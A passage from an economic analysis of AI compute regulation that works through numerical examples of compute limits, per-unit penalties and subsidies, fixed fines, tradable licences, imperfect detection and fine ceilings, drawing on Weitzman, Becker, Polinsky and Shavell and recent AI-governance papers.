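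A rough calculation in the worked example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the nominal rate is 3 and a developer that spends h on lawyers pays only 1/(1 + h) of the fine. Without lawyers, it would use 7 units whether the limit was 6 or 4. If it can hire lawyers and the limit is 6, it spends 2 on them, pays a third of the fine and uses 9 units. If the regulator lowers the limit to 4, the developer spends about 3 on lawyers and uses about 9.2 units. Most of the increase from 7 units comes from the reduced penalty, and tightening the limit adds only about 0.2 units. Under other assumptions about what lawyers can achieve, a tighter limit could still reduce compute, as Heyes points out.

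A fixed fine is the extreme case, because all the excess after the first bit is free. The developer responds as it did to the fixed cost of evaluations and reporting, either obeying or using the full 10 units. It obeys only if the fine is at least as large as the benefit it would give up:

F ≥ (b/2)(10 − L)²

The right-hand side is 18 for a limit of 4, as before, but only 8 for a limit of 6, so a fine of 10 enforces only the looser limit. Under a limit of 6, the developer keeps 42 by obeying and 40 by paying the fine, so it obeys and uses 6 units. Under a limit of 4, it keeps only 32 by obeying, so it pays the fine and uses 10 units. Tightening the limit from 6 to 4 therefore raises compute use by 4 units. The strictest limit that a fine of 10 can enforce is about 5.5.

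Viscusi and Zeckhauser concluded from this kind of reasoning that an agency without the resources to secure full compliance should usually set a less strict standard than it otherwise would. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, replied that their advice assumes lump-sum penalties and depends on the shape of the penalty. The worked example supports Jones. With a lump-sum fine of 10, loosening the limit from 4 to 6 lowers compute from 10 to 6. The same change has no effect with a per-unit rate of 3, and it raises compute from 7 to 8 with a quadratic charge at k = 1.

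When a statute fixes the fine, the regulator may be able to adjust only the limit. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* finds that setting the standard can then effectively substitute for setting the fine. With a fine of 10, a regulator can't enforce a limit of 4 units, but it can enforce a limit of 5.5.

If danger grows with compute, a fixed fine also restrains less dangerous developers but not more dangerous ones. Suppose again that the limit is 4 and the fine is 10. A developer that would use 8 units without regulation loses a benefit of 8 by obeying, so it obeys. One that would use 12 units would lose 32, so it pays the fine and keeps using 12.

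A fixed fine of 10 fails to enforce a limit of 4 on its own, as does a modest charge of 3 per excess unit, but the two together are enough. If it broke the limit, the developer would do best by using 7 units. It would pay 9 for the excess and 10 for the fine, and keep 26.5, which is less than the 32 it keeps by obeying. With the same per-unit charge, a fixed fine of 4.5 would already be enough.

Heyes explains that the level of the penalty influences whether a firm violates at all, but once it has decided to, only the marginal penalty affects how far it goes. Economists call this the principle of marginal deterrence. Because of it, a harsher penalty can lead to a larger violation. If the regulator replaced the rate of 3 with a fixed fine of 15, the developer would pay 15 instead of 9 and increase its compute from 7 units to 10.

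Evidence from pollution suggests that violators often partly comply with the rules. Heyes cites an early estimate by the White House Council on Environmental Quality that 65% of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but only 11% of the time, and that their excess emissions came to 10% of the standards. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a pure fixed fine, under which a violator would behave as if there were no limit. But breakdowns and fear of bad publicity could also explain them, and Heyes warns that official compliance figures are unreliable.

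### A flat penalty in a model of AI openness

The AI research closest to the fixed-fine case is on openness requirements. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, which makes closed models more expensive to offer. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat this extra expense as a flat penalty on developers whose models are not open enough, and study when a regulator should raise the penalty and when it should move the openness threshold.

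The game has two firms, a developer that has built a general-purpose model and a specialist that can improve it for a particular use. Openness runs from 0 for a fully closed model to 1 for a fully open one. The regulator announces a threshold T and a penalty F for falling short of it. The firms bargain over how to divide the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist then decides how much to improve it. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the developer earns less from selling access to it.

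Qiu and colleagues derive a condition for when the developer meets the threshold instead of keeping the model closed:

F ≥ T(dq₁ + q₀ − rq₁ − cq₁)

(The letters F, T, d, r, q₀ and q₁ replace the paper's notation because some of its symbols have other meanings here.) The developer would lose dq₁ in revenue by opening the model completely, where d is its share of the revenue and q₁ is the model's final performance. Documenting and releasing the model would cost it q₀, which is also the model's initial performance. It would gain rq₁ in reputation, and it would save cq₁ in running costs because users run an open model themselves. The threshold T multiplies the whole bracket because a developer that has to open its model only halfway gets half of each loss and gain.

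The result has the same structure as the fixed fine on compute. Until the penalty is large enough, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. Once it is large enough, the developer opens its model exactly as far as the threshold requires, and raising the penalty further has no effect. If the regulator keeps raising the threshold without raising the penalty, the developer eventually stops complying and closes the model again. A regulator should therefore raise the penalty when developers are ignoring the threshold, and move the threshold when they are meeting it.

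A model's initial performance largely determines which of these cases applies. A strong model earns a lot even if no specialist improves it, so it takes a larger penalty to make its developer open it up. A penalty too small to do this lowers both firms' payoffs without making the model more open. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty to characteristics such as the model's initial performance, so that developers of strong models cannot treat it as a business expense. If both the penalty and the threshold are very high, the developer withdraws the model.

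When the initial model is weak, regulation can benefit both firms. In one numerical example, initial performance is 0.1 and the developer keeps the model closed without regulation. A threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 lead it to open the model to 0.6. The specialist then improves the model, and final performance rises from about 0.10 to 0.27. The developer's payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109. The bargain makes this possible, because the threat of the penalty raises the developer's negotiated share from 0.53 to 0.97. The developer in the compute game has no partner to bargain with, so a penalty can only reduce what it keeps.

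The published condition doesn't fit this example because it uses the same final performance for closed and open models, although the specialist improves only the open one. With the numbers above, the condition implies that the developer will comply only if the penalty is at least about 0.195, so 0.05 should fail. Comparing the developer's two payoffs directly, with its share held at 0.97, shows that a penalty of about 0.035 is enough. The condition is still useful for seeing which costs and gains favor compliance and which discourage it, but a regulator shouldn't use it to set a penalty.

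The empirical support is also thin. Qiu and colleagues show that more capable models tend to be more closed, which their model predicts, but they have no data on how developers respond to a penalty. They acknowledge that a threshold might influence firms regardless of the penalty. Firms may treat the number as a target, or try to meet it because they expect competitors to. If that happens with compute, the announced limit could matter even under equal rates, where the formula gives it no effect.

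### The schemes side by side

The table shows how the developer responds under each scheme, with examples for limits of 6 and 4. The formulas apply when the limit is below a/b, the compute the developer would use without regulation, and the rate is no greater than a.

| Scheme | Compute the developer chooses | Example | Limit of 6 | Limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | (a − t)/b | t = 3 | 7 | 7 |
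| Penalty only | the larger of L and (a − p)/b | p = 3 | 7 | 7 |
| | | p = 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Subsidy rate below penalty rate | L, but at least (a − p)/b and at most (a − s)/b | s = 3, p = 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Subsidy rate above penalty rate | (a − s)/b if a − bL is below (s + p)/2, otherwise (a − p)/b | s = 8, p = 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Quadratic charge | (a + kL)/(b + k) | k = 1 | 8 | 7 |
| | | k = 9 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Fixed fine | L if F is at least (b/2)(a/b − L)², otherwise a/b | F = 10 | 6 | 10 |
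| | | F = 20 | 6 | 4 |

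## How a regulator that moves first sets the limit and the rate

The developer's benefit curve determines how it responds to a given limit and rates. A regulator that can work out these responses in advance can choose the limit and rates that lead to the result it wants. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the regulator) commits to a choice, and a follower (the developer) sees that choice and makes its best response.

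### Solving the game backwards

The regulator first needs to put a value on the danger. Assume that the expected harm to other people from x units of compute is

(d/2)x²

with d = 1.5. The first unit then does 0.75 of harm and the tenth does 14.25. Nobody has measured such a curve for AI, and this one is chosen only because it is easy to work with.

The regulator wants to maximize the net gain, which is the developer's net benefit minus this harm. For now, payments between the regulator and the developer don't count toward it, because one receives what the other loses.

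To solve the game, start with the last move. Under an equal-rate scheme, the developer will use (a − t)/b units, so choosing the rate amounts to choosing the compute. The regulator therefore asks which amount of compute it would like. One more unit adds a − bx to the developer's benefit and dx to the harm, and the two are equal at

x = a/(b + d)

In the example this is 10/2.5 = 4 units. The regulator then finds the rate that makes the developer stop there. The developer stops when its marginal value equals the rate, so the rate must equal the marginal harm at 4 units, which is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

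| Rate t | Compute | Developer's net benefit | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| 3 | 7 | 45.5 | 36.75 | 8.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 8.75 |

This solution determines the compute and the rate, but not the limit. With the penalty and subsidy rates both at 6, the developer uses 4 units of compute whatever the limit is. A penalty-only scheme works just as well with a limit of 4 and any rate of at least 6. To choose among these schemes, the regulator has to consider what public money costs, whether the developer believes its promises, and how much the regulator itself knows about the value of compute.

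The best limit and rate also depend on whether the regulator announces them before or after the developer buys its chips. The benefit curve already subtracts the cost of chips, which is right only if the developer has not yet bought them. Suppose it has bought enough chips for 10 units, at a cost of 3 per unit. It can't recover that money, so running another unit is now worth 13 − x instead of 10 − x, and a rate of 6 stops the developer at 7 units instead of 4. Society can't recover the cost of the chips either, so the best amount of compute rises to 5.2 units, which requires a rate of 7.8.

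*Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* uses the same gap for the opposite purpose, to increase output. Its regulator makes the firm install more capacity than the firm would choose. Once the firm has paid for the capacity, it ignores that cost and produces more. Firms with high running costs still leave some capacity idle, so a count of installed chips can overstate how much compute a developer uses.

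### What it costs to pay the developer

If the developer is free to leave the scheme, the regulator must pay it a subsidy of (b/2)(10 − x)² to hold it at x units, which makes up for what it could earn outside. Governments raise most of their money through taxes that discourage work and investment, so a unit of public money costs society more than one unit. In this example, the extra cost is assumed to be 0.3 per unit.

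Letting the developer use a little more compute now has a second advantage, because it reduces the subsidy. The regulator stops where

(10 − x) + 0.3(10 − x) = 1.5x

which gives x = 13/2.8, or about 4.64 units. The rate falls to 5.36 and the limit rises to 7.32. The developer receives about 14.3 for staying 2.68 units below the limit.

The adjustment from 4 to 4.64 units is small, and it raises the net gain only from 14.6 to 15.2 after subtracting the extra cost of the subsidy. The answer is the same whether or not the regulator cares about the developer's profits. The developer ends up with 50 either way, so the regulator only has to weigh the harm against the total cost of the subsidy.

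Legal authority over the developer would be worth more to the regulator than any adjustment of the rate. In the example, a regulator that can compel the developer can announce a limit of 4 and pay nothing, for a net gain of 20. That is about 4.8 more than it would gain without the power to compel.

### Whether the developer believes the announcement

With a rate of 6 and a limit of 7, the developer uses 4 units and expects a subsidy of 18. By the time the subsidy is due, the developer has already used the compute, so paying the 18 will not undo any harm, and it costs the public an extra 5.4. But collecting a penalty brings in money that the government would otherwise have to raise through taxes. If the regulator can decide at this point whether to apply its own rule, but cannot invent new charges, it will collect penalties and withhold subsidies.

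A developer that expects this will treat the scheme as if it had only penalties. If the law binds the developer, it uses 7 units, because it earns nothing by staying below the limit, and the net gain drops from 14.6 to 8.75. If the developer is free to leave the scheme, it does, because obeying a limit of 7 without a subsidy leaves it with only 45.5. It then uses 10 units, and the net gain is −25.

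The announced limit therefore matters again, even though the two announced rates are equal. A regulator whose promises nobody believes should announce a limit of 4 rather than 7. A developer bound by law will then use 4 units, and the regulator will have no subsidy to withhold. This remedy doesn't work for a voluntary scheme, which needs the subsidy to attract the developer.

The regulator could instead pay the lump sum of 42 at the start. It would then only have to collect the tax of 24, which it has an incentive to do. This moves the risk to the regulator, because the developer could take the money and relocate before the tax is due.

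In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) consider which side should move first. They cite a general result from earlier work that the leader in a Stackelberg game does at least as well as it would if both sides chose at the same time. In the compute game, for example, a regulator that chose at the same time as the developer would take the compute as given and see no reason to pay for restraint, just like the regulator that breaks its promise.

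Zhang and colleagues would let companies lead in civilian areas such as product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators cannot foresee how the technology will develop. They want the regulator to lead in military and safety-critical uses, and for any system above a capability threshold. Their argument supports letting the regulator lead on compute, at least where the harm is hard to reverse.

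Their framework also covers what they call incentive games, in which the leader rewards the follower for some choices. A reward that directly benefits only the follower can still leave the leader better off. In the voluntary compute scheme, for example, a subsidy of about 14 turns a net loss of 25 into a net gain of 15.

The framework is very general, which limits its use for studying compute. The company chooses an overall strategy, which determines how its AI scores on performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security. The regulator's rules then impose a cost that depends on those scores. Zhang and colleagues do not give formulas for these relationships or solve any cases. They do not explain how to measure the capability threshold, and compute is not a separate variable. They also assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Under that assumption,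 a developer offered a limit of exactly 7 would join, but a careful regulator would offer slightly more.

In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) use simulations to measure the advantage of moving first. A builder trains image classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. One regulator sets a maximum for unequal treatment of different groups, and another sets a maximum for the privacy budget, a measure of how much a model may reveal about individuals in its training data. Each regulator fines the builder in proportion to any excess over its maximum and pays nothing for doing better than required. This is the penalty-only scheme applied to unequal treatment and privacy instead of compute.

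In the gender task, the order of moves affected the privacy budget much more than unequal treatment. The privacy budget was 4 lower on average when the regulators moved first than when the builder did. When the builder moved first, the models' accuracy and the share of queries they answered were each about 5 percentage points higher, and unequal treatment was only 0.02 higher.

With an announcement but no fines, the builder's models met the specifications at first but later violated at least one in every game. Yaghini and colleagues then tried fines that the regulators set without knowing how much the builder minded them. With both penalty rates at 1, many of the models still treated groups too unequally. Raising both rates to 3 fixed this but led to larger privacy violations, so the privacy regulator raised its rate to 4.5. The models then met both requirements. Raising a rate did not always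 help, because some very high privacy penalties led to slightly larger privacy budgets.

A compute regulator could learn by trial in the same way. If the developer uses 7 units at a rate of 3 and 5 units at a rate of 5, the regulator can work out a and b from those two points on the developer's marginal-value line. This works only if the developer responds honestly each time. A developer that knew the regulator was learning might use more compute than it wanted, to convince the regulator that a high rate was futile, or less, to convince it that a low rate was enough. The simulated builder, by contrast, only adjusts its model to reduce its current loss.

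The regulators in the simulations also know roughly what the builder gives up by complying, because they train their own models on similar data. A compute regulator would lack this advantage. A small face classifier is easy to train, but a frontier model would take an enormous amount of the compute the regulator was trying to limit. Yaghini and colleagues warn that excessive fines drive builders away, but the builder in their model has no option to leave.

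### When the regulator does not know what compute is worth

Suppose the regulator has to announce its scheme without knowing a. It knows b and d, and that a has a mean of 10 and a variance of v². It could set a rate of 6 and let the developer choose how much compute to use, or it could fix compute at 4 with a high enough penalty. These are the equal-rate and penalty-only schemes, which led to the same result when the regulator knew a. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out which does better when the regulator is unsure of a.

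Write a as 10 + e, where e is the regulator's error. Under the fixed amount, the developer uses 4 units whatever e is, and the expected net gain is 20. Under the rate, it uses

4 + e/b

so it uses more when compute is more valuable than expected and less when it is less valuable. This flexibility is worth v²/b on average. But the amount of compute now varies, and variation is costly because the developer's marginal value falls with each unit while the marginal harm rises. The average cost is (b + d)v²/(2b²). Subtracting it gives the advantage of the rate over the fixed amount:

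v²/b − (b + d)v²/(2b²) = v²(b − d)/(2b²)

With v = 2, this is 4 × (−0.5)/2 = −1. The fixed amount is better, with an expected net gain of 20 compared with 19 for the rate.

Which instrument is better depends only on whether b or d is larger. The rate is better if the marginal value of compute falls faster than the marginal harm rises. With d = 0.5, for example, the rate would be better by 1. Greater uncertainty makes the choice more important but does not change which instrument is better.

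Weitzman points out that the risks are lopsided. When b is large, the two instruments perform almost equally well, because the developer's compute hardly changes even if the regulator misjudges the rate. But when b is small, a slight misjudgement changes compute a lot. If b were 0.5 instead of 1, the fixed amount would outperform the rate by 8 instead of 1. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. It would be foolish to set a price for flights and wait to see how many planes turned up, even if that attracted the cheapest ones.

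Nobody has estimated b or d for frontier AI, so we don't know which is larger. If scaling continues to pay off at nearly the same rate, b is small. If danger rises abruptly once models gain a particular capability, d is large around that point. Both possibilities favour a fixed amount of compute, but neither is certain, and a regulator that relied on them would still need to know where the dangerous point was.

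Uncertainty about harm affects the comparison only if it is correlated with the uncertainty about a. The two may well be correlated, because a discovery that makes compute more profitable could also make it more dangerous. Suppose that marginal harm is 1 higher than expected whenever a is 2 higher than expected, and 1 lower whenever a is 2 lower. Under a rate, the developer then uses the most compute when compute is most harmful, so the advantage of the fixed amount grows from 1 to 3.

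Having several developers favours the rate. If two developers, each half the size, replace the one in the example, each has a marginal value of a − 2x. When their values of a vary independently, their errors partly cancel out, so total compute varies less. A rate also lets the developer with the more valuable projects use more compute, while fixed individual limits do not. In the example, the rate now outperforms the limits by 0.5. The advantage disappears if the same discovery affects both developers, because they then behave like a single large one. This is a real possibility in AI, where competitors use similar methods.

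Governments may also disagree about which instrument to use. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Mideksa and Weitzman, 2019) studies jurisdictions that harm one another and choose their policies strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each follows the original rule but uses its own harm and costs. If two countries share the harm in the example equally, each faces a slope of 0.75. Since this is less than b = 1, each would choose a rate, although a single regulator responsible for one developer and all of the harm would choose a fixed amount.

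The formula leaves out practical matters such as measurement. Weitzman notes that it can be easy to test whether a firm has passed a threshold but hard to measure by how much. An inspector who can establish only that a training run exceeded the limit cannot calculate a per-unit charge.

### Licences with a subsidy and a penalty

A fixed limit ignores what the developer knows about its own compute, while a single rate lets the developer respond too strongly to that knowledge. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining the two. The regulator issues licences for a total amount, pays a subsidy for unused licences and charges a penalty, at a higher rate than the subsidy, for any use beyond the licences held.

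The worked example shows why this can help. Let a be either 8 or 12, with equal chances, which gives v = 2. If the regulator knew a, it would want 3.2 units when a is 8 and 4.8 when a is 12. Suppose it announces a limit of 4, a subsidy rate of 4.8 and a penalty rate of 7.2. If a is 8, the fourth unit is worth less to the developer than the subsidy, so the developer cuts back to 3.2. If a is 12, the next unit is worth more than the penalty, so the developer goes up to 4.8.

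| Scheme | Compute if a = 8 | Compute if a = 12 | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Equal rates of 6 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| Limit 4, subsidy 4.8, penalty 7.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 20.8 |

The combined scheme reaches the best possible result in both cases, but it would not be perfect if a could take other values. At a = 9 the regulator wants 3.6 units, but the developer stays at 4. At a = 14 the regulator wants 5.6, but the developer uses 6.8. The scheme still keeps compute closer to the target than a single rate would, and unlike a fixed amount, it responds to large surprises.

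The licences matter more when there are several developers. Suppose the two half-sized developers each get licences for 2 units. If one has a = 12 and the other a = 8, the first buys a licence for one unit from the second at a price of 6. Total compute stays at 4 units, but more of it goes to the developer that values it more. If both have a = 8, the licence price would fall to 4, so they sell some licences back to the regulator at 4.8 instead. If both have a = 12, the price would rise to 8, so they pay the penalty of 7.2 on some extra compute. The licence price therefore stays between the subsidy and the penalty.

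| Scheme for two developers | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Fixed amount of 2 each | 20 |
| Equal rates of 6 | 20.5 |
| Tradable licences for 4 units in total | 21 |
| The same licences with a subsidy of 4.8 and a penalty of 7.2 | 21.4 |

Without trade, choosing how far apart to set the two rates is harder for the regulator. Kennedy and colleagues find that the best price schedule is steeper when the regulator is more uncertain about costs overall, because a steep schedule holds down total pollution. The best schedule is flatter when firms differ in ways the regulator can observe, because a steep one makes firms face different prices for their next unit.

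A regulator could also add more steps until the charge matched the harm. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* objects that Weitzman's case for quantities holds only if the state has to use a single tax rate even though harm does not rise in a straight line. In the example, a charge of 0.75x² would make the developer pay for the whole harm. The developer would then use a/(b + d) units, the amount the regulator wants, for any value of a. This is the quadratic charge from the previous section, with k = 1.5 and a limit of zero.

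Such a regulator could still announce a limit L and charge only for the harm in excess of what L units would do:

0.75x² − 0.75L²

A developer below the limit would receive money. With a limit of 4 and a = 10, it would use 4 units and pay nothing. But even though the rate now rises with compute, the next unit adds 1.5x in charges wherever the limit is. The limit therefore again changes only a lump sum and doesn't affect how much compute the developer uses.

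Weitzman anticipates this objection. He describes his problem as second-best and says there is no good theoretical reason to consider only a single price or a single quantity. He mentions a two-tier price as one alternative, but sets such options aside because simple instructions are easier to understand and more common in practice. A charge that follows harm also requires the regulator to know the whole harm curve, which for AI is probably a more serious obstacle than complexity.

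### When the developer thinks the danger is small

Weitzman's regulator lacks information about costs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator that does not know how dangerous a developer believes its algorithm is. They assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. Their model has two periods and one developer, which has already designed an algorithm. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is. In the second, the developer can release it fully or withdraw it.

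The obvious tax is to make the developer liable for the harm that actually occurs, which leads to the best outcome if the developer and society hold the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects to owe less. In the compute game, a developer that believed d was 0.5 when it was really 1.5 would plan for a third of the true liability and use about 6.7 units (10/1.5) instead of 4.

A tax set in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, avoids part of this problem. In the compute game it avoids the whole problem, since a developer facing a rate of 6 per unit uses 4 units whatever it thinks of the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues find two remaining difficulties in their richer model. The developer may suffer some of the harm itself, in which case its beliefs still affect its choices. It also expects the test to go well, so it overvalues testing and tests on too many people.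 A tax could correct for both if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs. If the regulator had to ask, the developer would pretend to be more worried than it was, because worried developers pay less.

When developers' beliefs are private, the best simple tax per user gets the size of the test right only on average. A limit on users does better. The regulator caps the number of users in the first period, looks at the results, and then approves or withdraws the algorithm. Every developer wants at least as many users as the regulator wants it to have, so they all go up to the cap, and the regulator does not need to know their beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could achieve the same result if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number of users, which would make it effectively a quantity limit.

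This regulator makes no promises and sets the second-period rule only after seeing the test results. It doesn't need to commit in advance because its best decision at that stage is also the one it would have wanted to announce. It also doesn't need to pay the developer a reward afterwards, so it avoids the problem that undermines the compute subsidy. The model also assumes the government can redistribute tax revenue at no extra cost.

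The result again seems to favor quantity limits, but for a different reason. Weitzman's developer has useful information, because when a is high, compute really is more valuable and society should want more of it. In this model, welfare is measured using society's beliefs, so the optimistic developer is mistaken from the regulator's point of view, and a limit loses nothing by ignoring that optimism.

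The difference is large in the worked example. Suppose compute is always worth 10 − x, but the developer believes it is worth either 8 − x or 12 − x. A rate of 6 again leads the developer to use 2 or 6 units. The expected net gain is now 15, compared with 20 under a fixed amount, because the variation in use brings no benefit. The combined scheme, which was best when the developer was right, now yields 19.2. The regulator therefore has to judge whether a developer that wants more compute than expected has better information or is mistaken. If the developer may also be too pessimistic, a cap has another weakness, because it cannot make the developer use more compute.

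Some developers already limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before wider deployment. Their model fits this kind of decision better than it fits a limit on compute. It counts users rather than computing operations and starts when the algorithm already exists, so it leaves out training compute and any harm an AI model does inside the company before release. It also assumes that the developer obeys the cap, whereas a compute regulator has to detect violations and set a penalty that deters them.

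## Weak detection, capped fines and false claims for subsidy

In the analysis so far, the regulator sees every unit of compute and collects every penalty in full. A real regulator would miss some compute, and the law would usually cap the fine for the compute it found. Some companies could also collect subsidies without giving anything up.

### The effective rate

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. For a developer considering exceeding a compute limit, the expected cost of each excess unit is the effective rate, which is the penalty rate multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

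Suppose the penalty is 6 per unit above a limit of 4, but the regulator finds only a quarter of the excess compute. The effective penalty is then 1.5 per excess unit, and the developer uses 8.5 units instead of 4. To bring use back to 4, the regulator has to charge 24 for each excess unit it finds. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, give the general rule that if the chance of detection is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that chance. In the example, one more unit does 6 of harm when the developer is using 4, and 6 divided by a quarter is 24.

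Raising a fine costs a regulator almost nothing, whereas catching offenders is expensive (Becker cites an estimate of about $2,000 per arrest for seven major American felonies in the 1960s). A regulator could double the penalty rate, halve its inspections and leave the effective rate unchanged. Polinsky and Shavell, following Becker, conclude that a regulator that can choose both should set the fine as high as possible and save money on detection, except when offenders dislike risk. A small chance of a ruinous fine hurts such offenders more than a certain fine of the same average amount. This may apply to a young company with a single product.

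### When fines have a ceiling

The bargain ends when the fine reaches the most that the law allows or that the developer can pay. Call this ceiling M, and let q be the chance that the regulator discovers a violation. Assume for now that it then learns the whole excess. The developer expects to pay qp(x − L) until the fine reaches the ceiling, and qM from then on, so any further compute is free. To enforce a limit of 4, the regulator needs both

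qp ≥ 6 and qM ≥ 18

If qp is below 6, the developer gains by going slightly over the limit. If qM is below 18, it gains by ignoring the limit, as it did when a fixed fine was too small.

Raising the penalty rate helps with only one of these conditions, while better detection helps with both. With a ceiling of 40 and a rate of 24, the fine reaches the ceiling at about 1.7 excess units. If the chance of detection is 25%, the developer therefore uses 10 units, expects to pay 10 and keeps 40 on average, compared with 32 if it obeyed. Raising the rate to 240 would not change its choice, but raising the chance of detection to 45% would make it obey.

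| Largest possible fine | Detection needed to enforce a limit of 4 | Strictest limit enforceable with 25% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 6.8 |
| 40 | 45% | 5.5 |
| 72 | 25% | 4 |
| 200 | 9% | 0 |

The table assumes that the penalty rate is high enough. If the largest possible fine is below 18, even perfect detection can't enforce a limit of 4. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment, and he knew of no prominent theory that explained this. A cap on fines would explain it, at least for companies.

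Since detection costs money, the regulator may want a looser limit. Suppose the largest fine is 72 and each percentage point of detection costs 0.2. Enforcing a limit of 4 then costs 5, which reduces the net gain from 20 to 15. A limit of 4.6 requires only about 20% detection and leaves a net gain of 15.5 after enforcement costs. Polinsky and Shavell likewise recommend tolerating a little too much of a harmful activity, because that small excess does barely more harm than good and preventing it isn't worth much.

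How the regulator searches also matters. It might fully audit one developer in four, or find a quarter of the undeclared compute at every developer. Without a cap on fines, a developer that cares only about its average payment would treat these alike. With a cap, searching every developer is far more effective. Suppose a developer declares 4 units and conceals another 6. A regulator that searches every developer finds 1.5 of the concealed units and, at a rate of 24 per unit, would fine the developer 36. Even if the law caps the fine at 18, the developer pays that amount for certain and gains nothing by cheating. If the regulator instead fully audits one developer in four, the cap has to be 72 to deter the same violation.

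For this to work, the regulator must charge for every undeclared unit it finds. If it charged only when declared and discovered compute together exceeded 4 units, a developer could declare nothing and use 10. The regulator would find only 2.5 units and charge nothing.

A higher chance of catching large violations can also make up for a fine that stops rising. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of police working harder to catch kidnappers who kill their victims. With compute, the chance may rise without extra effort by the enforcer, because a larger excess takes more chips and electricity and is harder to hide. If each excess unit raises the chance of discovery by one eighth, a flat fine of 48 has the same expected cost as a charge of 6 per unit, and the developer obeys the limit of 4.

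### Ceilings in European law and in contracts

The EU AI Act has such a ceiling. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the Act's duties, not for using too much compute, but they show roughly what European legislators consider a severe fine.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the chance of detection were a quarter, its expected fine would be at most €150 million, and it would break any rule that cost more than that to obey. A developer with very low turnover would face a fine of at most €15 million, however large its training run. In the worked example, 3% of turnover reaches the necessary fine of 72 only if the developer's turnover is at least 2,400, which is 48 times its net benefit without regulation.

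Prison is a possible response to this problem, and the bill by Sanders and Casar would make it a penalty for some violations. Polinsky and Shavell would first raise fines as high as possible, because prisons are expensive and a fine only transfers money. They would add prison only when the extra deterrence prevents enough harm to justify the expense.

Contract penalties may be capped even lower, because courts can refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models this for firms that sell expert work done partly by AI. Such a firm may promise to pay its client if the work fails, as evidence that it still has people who can catch the AI's mistakes. If the client can prove only half of all failures, the payment must be at least twice the loss to cover the client's losses on average. The regulator that raised its rate from 6 to 24 made the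 same adjustment, dividing the original rate by the chance of detection.

According to Bauer, American law enforces agreed damages only up to the loss itself. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and they have upheld a default interest rate four times the standard rate. Bauer therefore sets the enforceable multiple of the loss at 1 for the United States and 4 for England, although the true English ceiling may be higher. A voluntary compute agreement that charged 24 for 6 of harm would need a multiple of 4, which an English court might enforce but an American court would not. Statutory fines aren't subject to these limits on agreed damages.

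The firm also can't pay more than it has, and in Bauer's model a shortage of money can lower the legal ceiling too. The model assumes that an English court enforces a promise to pay a high multiple of the work's value only if such promises distinguish firms with competent staff from firms without. They do so only if clients expect courts to enforce them, so the expected multiple settles at 4 if it starts above about 1.8 and at 1 if it starts below. In one simulation, insurers withdraw so much cover that firms can pay only 1.5 times the value of the work. The expected multiple drops below 1.8 in the third period and keeps falling to 1, even though the insurers later return. If they return after a single period, it recovers to 4.

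Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised competent staff as a legitimate interest in this sense. Firms could also rewrite the promise as a price adjustment, which the English rule on penalties doesn't cover. The legal collapse is therefore speculative. The limit on what a firm can pay is much less speculative, and it also applies to a regulator's fines.

### Mistaken fines and the decision to join

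A regulator that can't measure compute accurately will sometimes fine a developer that obeyed the limit. Polinsky and Shavell show that missing violators and fining the innocent both weaken deterrence, because each narrows the gap between the expected fine for violating and the expected fine for obeying. If a developer has a 25% chance of a fine when it ignores the limit and a 5% chance when it obeys, obeying reduces the chance by only 20 percentage points. Enforcing a limit of 4 then takes a fine of at least 90, instead of the 72 that would be enough if obedient developers were never fined.

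When the scheme is compulsory, a larger fine can offset these mistakes, if the law allows it. In a voluntary scheme, a larger fine also drives away honest developers. Suppose a developer gets 25 for joining and must then keep to 4 units. If it joins and obeys, it has 57 before any mistaken fine, compared with 50 if it stays out. It will therefore join only if it expects to lose no more than 7 to mistaken fines.

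| Chance of a fine if it ignores the limit | Chance of a fine if it obeys | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine at which an honest developer joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 90 | 140 |
| 25% | 10% | 120 | 70 |
| 50% | 5% | 40 | 140 |

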